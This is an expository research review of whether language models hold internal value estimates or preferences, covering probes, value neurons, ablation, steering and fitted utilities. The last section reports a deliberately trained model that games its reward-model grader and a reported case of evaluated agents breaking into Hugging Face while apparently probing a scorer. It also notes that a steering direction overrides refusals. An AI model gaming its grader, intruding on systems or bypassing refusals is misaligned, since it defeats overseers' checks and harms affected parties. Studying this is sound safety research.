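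The judge takes part if the model evaluates a draft and revises it. R1-Zero learned to do something like this without any training as a judge. It began checking earlier steps in its reasoning, often starting with the word "wait". An experimenter could test whether such a check affects what the model does next by changing its verdict from "wrong" to "right" and seeing whether the model still revises the step.

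When a network is used as a judge, its weights alone may not determine which answer it prefers. A rubric that rewards brevity and one that rewards detail can make the same network rank two answers in opposite orders. The ranking then depends on both the network and its instructions, and whoever writes the rubric can change the ranking without any training.

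## Do trained language models carry value estimates of their own?

A language model deployed without a critic or reward model may still carry an estimate of value that training left in its own *activations*, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for every token. The argument from absence doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to networks that developers have removed. To show that a model has such an estimate, researchers have to decode it from the activations and then establish that the model uses it.

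### Reading a number off a network

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe. A researcher runs the model on many texts, records the activations $h$ of one layer, and labels each text with the quantity of interest, such as whether the model went on to answer correctly. The simplest probe computes

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $\hat{y}$ is close to the labels, while the language model's weights stay fixed. If the probe also predicts the labels of new texts, the layer carries information about the quantity.

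The model need not use that information. Take a tiny network that receives two numbers, copies both into its hidden layer and outputs the first. A probe can read the second number perfectly, but changing it in the hidden layer would never change the output. A probe can also succeed by means of a stand-in. If long questions tend to be hard, a probe for difficulty will work on any layer that records length. (The probes for chess concepts in AlphaZero had the same limits.)

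Researchers therefore also intervene on the activations. In *ablation*, they set some activations to zero and see what the model can no longer do. In *steering*, they add a multiple of the probe's direction, replacing $h$ with $h + c\,w$, and see whether the model's choices change. Probing and intervention can give different results. An informal forum post, *I built a public arena where people attack a pro human*, describes a direction for human values in a 32-billion-parameter model. The direction separated held-out examples perfectly at every layer tested, but steering along it worked only at early-middle layers.

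Even probing a model's internal states for preferences can mislead. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) used probes to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper concluded that the model encodes preference only as a comparison, because a probe that scored each reply separately was right 21.75% of the time. But guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and reversing the probe's verdicts would have been right 78.25% of the time, so the result was poor evidence that single replies carry no preference information. The revised version finds that linear probes can't settle the question, and that the answer depends on controls missing from the earlier measurements.

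### Neurons that forecast success

The most direct search for a critic inside a language model is by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They gave language models problems with checkable answers and recorded one layer's activations at each step of the answers. A small network with one hidden layer then learned to turn the activations into a value estimate $V$. Its training reduced the squares of these errors:

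$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}) \ \text{ during the answer}, \qquad \delta = r - V(s_T) \ \text{ at the end}$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\gamma$ is 0.99999. Training moves each estimate towards the next one, and the last estimate towards the result. This is temporal-difference learning, the method that trained the critic on the grid, so the probe is a critic for a fixed policy.

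Each input to the probe is one coordinate of the layer's activations, which Xu and colleagues call a neuron. They then ranked the neurons by the total size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked. The probe predicted success about as well with under 1% of the neurons as with all of them. They named the remaining neurons *value neurons*. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they used for most of their interventions, a layer has 3,584 neurons, so 1% is about 36.

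The probe estimated success from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Its score is how often a question that the model would get right received a higher estimate than one it would get wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four other models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 0.67, the length of the question alone averaged 0.62, and the model's stated confidence averaged 0.52. For the smallest of the four models, length predicted success better than the value neurons did on both sets. The comparison slightly favoured the value neurons, because their figures come from whichever degree of pruning worked best.

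At the end of the answer, the score was mostly above 0.8. This is less surprising, because by then the activations can reflect the whole chain of reasoning.

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to detect the error signal $\delta$, which Herd and others compare to dopamine in the brain. At each paragraph break in an answer, they had the model finish the answer several times and used the share of correct results as the value. The probe's target was the change in value from one break to the next, and they kept only changes larger than 0.3 for both training and testing. One neuron in the fifth layer peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. They call such neurons *dopamine neurons*. The rank correlation between the probe's output and the measured changes averaged only 0.28 across all layers of one model.

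The dopamine probe was still useful for choosing between candidate answers. Xu and colleagues had the model write four candidates for each next paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy across three models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when candidates were chosen at random and 67.3% when the model was asked how likely each was to be correct. The researchers' search makes the choice here, much as it did when Liu and colleagues reused a discarded value model. The result shows that the activations contain information that can guide a search, but not whether the model uses that information when no search is added.

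The value neurons didn't come from a critic either, since the 7-billion-parameter model learned its maths by GRPO, which doesn't use one. Xu and colleagues also trained a value probe on its base model, before any reinforcement learning, and compared the top 1% of neurons in each model. The overlap works out at about 16 of the 36, where chance would give fewer than one. Reinforcement learning seems to have started from information already in the base model.

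### What happens when the neurons are switched off

To test whether the model needs its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a single layer to zero and retested the model on MATH500. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers tested one at a time, and to 1.2% in the worst layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%, and zeroing neurons picked by a next-word probe left it at 76.4%. Zeroing neurons picked by the two standard methods of finding important neurons for model compression lowered it to 71.6% and 65.8%.

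They then tried the second layer's value neurons on other tasks, including two that only require recalling facts:

| Test | Kind of task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition maths | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC | Science questions | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2 | 24.2 |

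Recall hardly changed, so the model had not simply stopped working. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons may be tied specifically to reward.

Answer length could also explain the difference between maths and recall. A maths answer can run to hundreds of tokens, whereas the name of a capital city takes a few. If the damage caused an error that ruined the answer at 0.3% of tokens, a 200-token answer would avoid such errors with a probability of $0.997^{200}$, or 55%, and a five-token answer with a probability of 98.5%. Damage to any ability that the model needs at every step could therefore produce the pattern in the table, whether or not the neurons have anything to do with value. A long task with no answer to work out, such as copying out a text, would be a better control than recall.

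*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that switching off a small set of "keystone" neurons makes a language model collapse completely, while switching off the same number of random or large-weight neurons does far less damage. Comparing value neurons with random neurons therefore shows that the value neurons are important, but not what they are important for. Xu and colleagues did also test several known kinds of critical neuron in the second layer. The most damaging kind lowered MATH500 accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons.

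They call the evidence from their ablations preliminary and name two unresolved problems. A probe trained on a different sample of answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with those whose activations are unusually large. They have not tested models above 32 billion parameters or tasks without a checkable result. They thank Nell Watson for an independent pre-registered replication but do not report its results.

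Researchers could learn more from a gentler intervention than setting neurons to zero. If the model uses an estimate of its chance of success, lowering that estimate halfway through a sound proof should make it go back and check, and raising it after a mistake should make it carry on. Setting neurons to zero tests neither prediction, since the later layers may never have received that value. Xu and colleagues suggest targeted steering of this kind as a natural next step.

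### A forecast is not yet a preference

If all of this worked and the model did check its proofs when the estimate fell, the estimate would help choose the model's actions, as AlphaZero's value head does. But it would still be a forecast of whether an answer will be correct. Such a forecast doesn't measure how much the model values being correct, just as a tennis player's accurate forecast that she is about to lose doesn't measure how much she wants to win.

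A probe for value also requires the experimenters to choose a reward first, and here they defined $r$ as correctness. If they had instead set $r$ to 1 for every answer longer than 300 words, the same procedure might have found neurons that predict long answers, but this would not show that the model prefers long answers.

Asking a model to give wrong answers on purpose could separate the forecast from the preference. If the neurons predict correctness, the estimate should fall. If they track how well things are going by the model's own standards, it should stay high as long as the model succeeds in answering incorrectly.

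Training on a reward can strengthen the link between a model's internal value signal and its behaviour. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) studied a direction in a 4-billion-parameter model that seems to represent how good or bad an outcome is, before and after reinforcement learning in mazes. The direction predicted the remaining return much better after training. Before training, intervening on it removed 1.8% of a measured difference in the model's action probabilities, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. After training, the same intervention removed 19.3%.

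The readout for the same outcome still depended on what had come before it. That would rule it out as a utility function over outcomes alone, but not as one over whole histories, like the return.

### Traces of the feedback

A researcher can also look for what a model has learned from its training feedback, rather than for forecasts of success. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models, the largest with 2 billion parameters, on rewards that they knew exactly. In one task, they used PPO to train three of the models to continue film reviews with positive words. The reward came from a published list in which people had rated each word from −4 to +4, so "great" was worth 3.1 and "dreadful" −1.9 before scaling. In two other tasks, they used DPO to make models either more helpful and harmless or more toxic.

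They built sets of three texts that the feedback would rate differently, such as texts calling a film great, okay or awful. For each set, they measured how far the activations for the good and bad versions were from those for the neutral version. They then trained a probe to predict these distances, counting them as positive for good versions and negative for bad ones. If training had taught the model the word list, the probe's predictions for single words should match the list's ratings.

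The probes' predicted ratings barely correlated with the true ones, with rank correlations of 0.042, 0.093 and 0.023 for the three models. Only the second differed significantly from zero. The probes got the sign right for 76% to 92% of words, but one rated "precious" at −0.81 when its true rating was 2.7. Marks and colleagues found larger errors for words that the model seldom wrote, which fits the idea that a policy learns about its reward only for the actions it takes.

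On the helpfulness and toxicity tasks, where the probe only had to tell good from bad, it was right at least 99.8% of the time. The researchers chose the labels, though, and for the toxicity task they swapped them so that toxic text counted as good. A probe that can separate toxic from harmless text will score equally well with the labels either way round, so its accuracy doesn't show which of the two a model favours. The probe might well have succeeded too on a model that had never received any feedback.

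Marks and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out features of the activations that seemed relevant to positive reviews, then switched those features off. As expected, the average reward fell slightly in two models, from 2.07 to 1.96 and from 1.95 to 1.69, but it stayed at 1.43 in the third.

### Utilities fitted to a model's answers

Both of those approaches start from a reward that somebody else defined. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, start from the model's own choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models had to reply "A" or "B". To these answers the researchers fitted a utility for every outcome, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

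$$P(\text{picks } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $\Phi(d)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $d$. If two outcomes have means that differ by 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick the better one 84% of the time. As with Bradley–Terry scores, the gaps between means come from how consistently the model chooses.

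Larger models gave more decisive answers and contradicted themselves less. Random choices among three outcomes form a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the fitted utilities from activations, and the probes worked better in larger models. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, including some that value AIs above people. They also say that a reward model guides the text a language model writes and should not be "conflated with an LLM's own internal values".

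The consistency is real, but a simple rule could produce it. A model that always picked the more pleasant-sounding description, or the one that came first alphabetically, would have no cycles either. The absence of cycles shows that some ranking fits the answers, which is all that a utility in the summary sense requires, but not that the model would act on that ranking.

Criticism of this work has focused on the questions put to the models. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) caution in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the format in which researchers elicit preferences substantially shapes what they measure. If the only possible answers are "A" and "B", a model that values two people's lives equally cannot say so. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and pool the answers, which cancels out bias toward the first option. But a model that answers "A" both times has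 chosen each outcome once, and the pooled figure of 50% records this contradiction as indifference.

A forum post, *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, raises the further doubt that the model may be playing a character and predicting what that character would answer. Picking the parrot also has no consequences, because the choice is hypothetical. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can't strategically pursue bad goals unless its preferences influence its behaviour. Earlier work usually prompted models to behave in a particular way, which confuses preference with following instructions, so Slama and colleagues compare stated preferences with later behaviour in five leading models.

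A model's choices also combine its preferences with its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate the two much as Savage did, by estimating both. They ask a model how likely the unknown facts are, record its decision, and compute the weights on each kind of error that would make the decision sensible. For example, if a model recommends treatment whenever it puts the chance of a disease above 20%, it is acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as a needless treatment, because $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8 \times 1$. The fitted weights describe the model's priorities separately from its beliefs, which a critic's $V$ cannot do.

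### Directions that change what a model chooses

A fitted utility is a researcher's summary of a model's choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for something corresponding to it inside two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let it choose which one to do, so the choices determined what happened next. They fitted utilities to these choices as Mazeika and colleagues had, then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations at the end of the task's description.

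The predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and nearly as strongly on topics left out of the probe's training. This alone is weak evidence that the probe detects the model's evaluation of a task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a forum post on probes of the same kind, points out that a model may represent that something is a maths problem and also happen to choose maths problems. The probe would then be detecting the type of task. If a direction carries the model's evaluation, the reading along it should change when the model's preference changes but the task stays the same.

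Gilg and colleagues ran several tests of that kind. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the probe's score for tasks about cheese, and across many such prompts the changes in score correlated with the changes in choice at about 0.95. They also had Gemma play an evil character. By default, the probe scored answers to harmful requests 4.52 points below answers to harmless ones, but for the evil character it scored them 1.15 points above. With a probe trained on a separate network that only encodes text, the difference rose only from −3.23 to −1.01, so the wording of the conversation accounts for some of the shift but apparently not the reversal.

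They then steered Gemma's choices. While Gemma read a pair of tasks, they added the direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, at 6% of the activations' usual size. Gemma chose the task that received the added direction about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The forum post had reported a shift of only about 17% on borderline tasks. The same direction also controlled the choices of six other characters that Gemma played.

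For this model, then, there is a number in the deployed network that ranks tasks, moves with the model's preferences and changes its choices when somebody changes it. No critic or reward model in language-model training comes as close to meeting the four conditions. The result has limits, however, and some are severe:

- **It holds for one model.** Steering did not produce a comparable swing in Qwen, although Qwen's probe made the more accurate predictions.
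- **It depends on the character.** The default character's probe predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of their variation. Between Qwen's default character and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, probes did not transfer at all.
- **The direction isn't unique.** Several directions at right angles to one another predict the same preferences on familiar tasks, so a researcher can't read off *the* utility.

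It is also unclear whether the direction represents liking. It separates true statements from false ones, and steering along it overrides the model's refusals of harmful requests. Given those findings, it could equally represent something like "go along with this" rather than "this is good". Gilg and colleagues consider the narrower worry that the direction tracks obedience to the character's instructions, and reply that steering can make the model choose a task that goes against those instructions.

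Nothing in these experiments connects the direction to a reward model. Developers tuned Gemma on feedback, which probably contributed to its preference for harmless tasks. But the probe was fitted to Gemma's choices, so it would have picked up whatever produced them, whether or not that came from a reward model. Training two copies of the same base model on reward models that favor opposite choices, then comparing the resulting directions, would show how much of the ranking comes from the reward model.

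### Models that aim at their grader

A model could also represent the reward model that grades it, work out what would score highly, and do that. Its behavior would then depend less on its own preferences than on its beliefs about the grader's. Language models already have the concepts they would need for this, a point Turner came to accept.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a study led by Anthropic, built such a model deliberately. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about errors in reward models, which were supposedly giving high scores to odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors but not others. It also showed habits that the documents had described but that training had never rewarded.

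The spread to held-back habits is the important finding. If the model aimed to do whatever reward models score highly, it would add a new habit as soon as it had read that they score it highly, but it would have had no reason to do so if it had only learned a set of rewarded quirks. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three uncovered the objective, using methods that included reading its activations, manipulating its behaviour and searching its training data.

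The study shows that a language model can acquire this aim, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces it, because the researchers supplied both the beliefs and the incentive. A case outside such experiments involved OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

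A model of this sort comes closest to having a reward model as its utility function, but that function depends on the model's beliefs about reward models rather than on the network that developers trained. The errors in the Anthropic study were invented, so the scores the model was pursuing existed only in those beliefs. Editing a real reward model would not have changed its answers. Convincing it that reward models no longer gave higher scores for chocolate might have, and this would also test whether it was still pursuing high scores or had come to add chocolate to everything out of habit.
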